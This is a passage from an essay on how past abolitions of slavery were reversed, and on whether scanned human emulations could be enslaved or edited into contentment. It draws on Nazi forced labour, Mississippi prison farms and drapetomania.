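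Gains in freedom have often been reversed. While serfdom was disappearing in western Europe, landlords in eastern Europe were imposing it on peasants whose ancestors had been free to move. Napoleon restored slavery in Guadeloupe in 1802, eight years after France had abolished it, and slavery lasted there until 1848. In China, slavery declined and revived several times under different dynasties.

The largest modern reversals came in industrial states. Nazi Germany used about eleven million forced labourers during the Second World War, and at the peak they made up about a quarter of its workforce. The Soviet Union held millions more in camps and labour settlements. From 1901 Mississippi used the convict exception in the American ban on slavery to run a profitable prison farm, where prisoners picked cotton under threat of whipping.

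In these cases, governments either enslaved people themselves or lent their police to those who did. A law against private ownership gives little protection when the state wants the labour. Richer economies and better schools didn't prevent it either, since Germany in 1933 had some of the best universities in the world. Nazi forced labour ended because other countries' armies defeated Germany. If a government enslaved emulations and its economy then grew as fast as Hanson expects, other countries' armies might soon be unable to defeat it.

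Reversing abolition could also expose emulations made long before the reversal to enslavement. A scan made in a free country would still work a century later, whereas nobody freed in 1833 was still alive to be enslaved in 1933. Britain's approach of ending the slave trade before slavery itself wouldn't help, because an owner with one template could copy it instead of importing more workers.

### Workers whom the owner has chosen

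Slaveholders could choose whom to buy, separate families and punish anyone who resisted, but each generation of slaves was born wanting much the same things as everyone else. In 1851 a Louisiana doctor named Samuel Cartwright declared that slaves who ran away had a disease, which he called drapetomania, and recommended preventing it partly by whipping. He couldn't remove the wish to leave, but the owner of an emulation might be able to edit that wish out or copy someone who never had it.

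If owners could choose emulations for their contentment, nearly every comparison with abolition would be weaker. Planters told visitors that their slaves were happy, and runaways and rebels proved them wrong. Equiano could write about slavery because years of it hadn't stopped him from wanting to be free. But a visitor could interview every one of these emulations in private and hear only praise. Campaigners would then have to argue, as Schwitzgebel and Garza do, that someone can wrong a happy servant by making her that way, and it would be much harder to win public support with that argument.

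Brown says that none of the British campaigners really asked slaves what they wanted, and that almost all expected the freed people to go on working much as before. An emulation's supporters could do better, because the person scanned had opinions before any owner chose or altered her. If the lawyer had left a record of what she wanted for her copies, or an unedited copy were still running, a court could compare the contented worker with the woman she was copied from.
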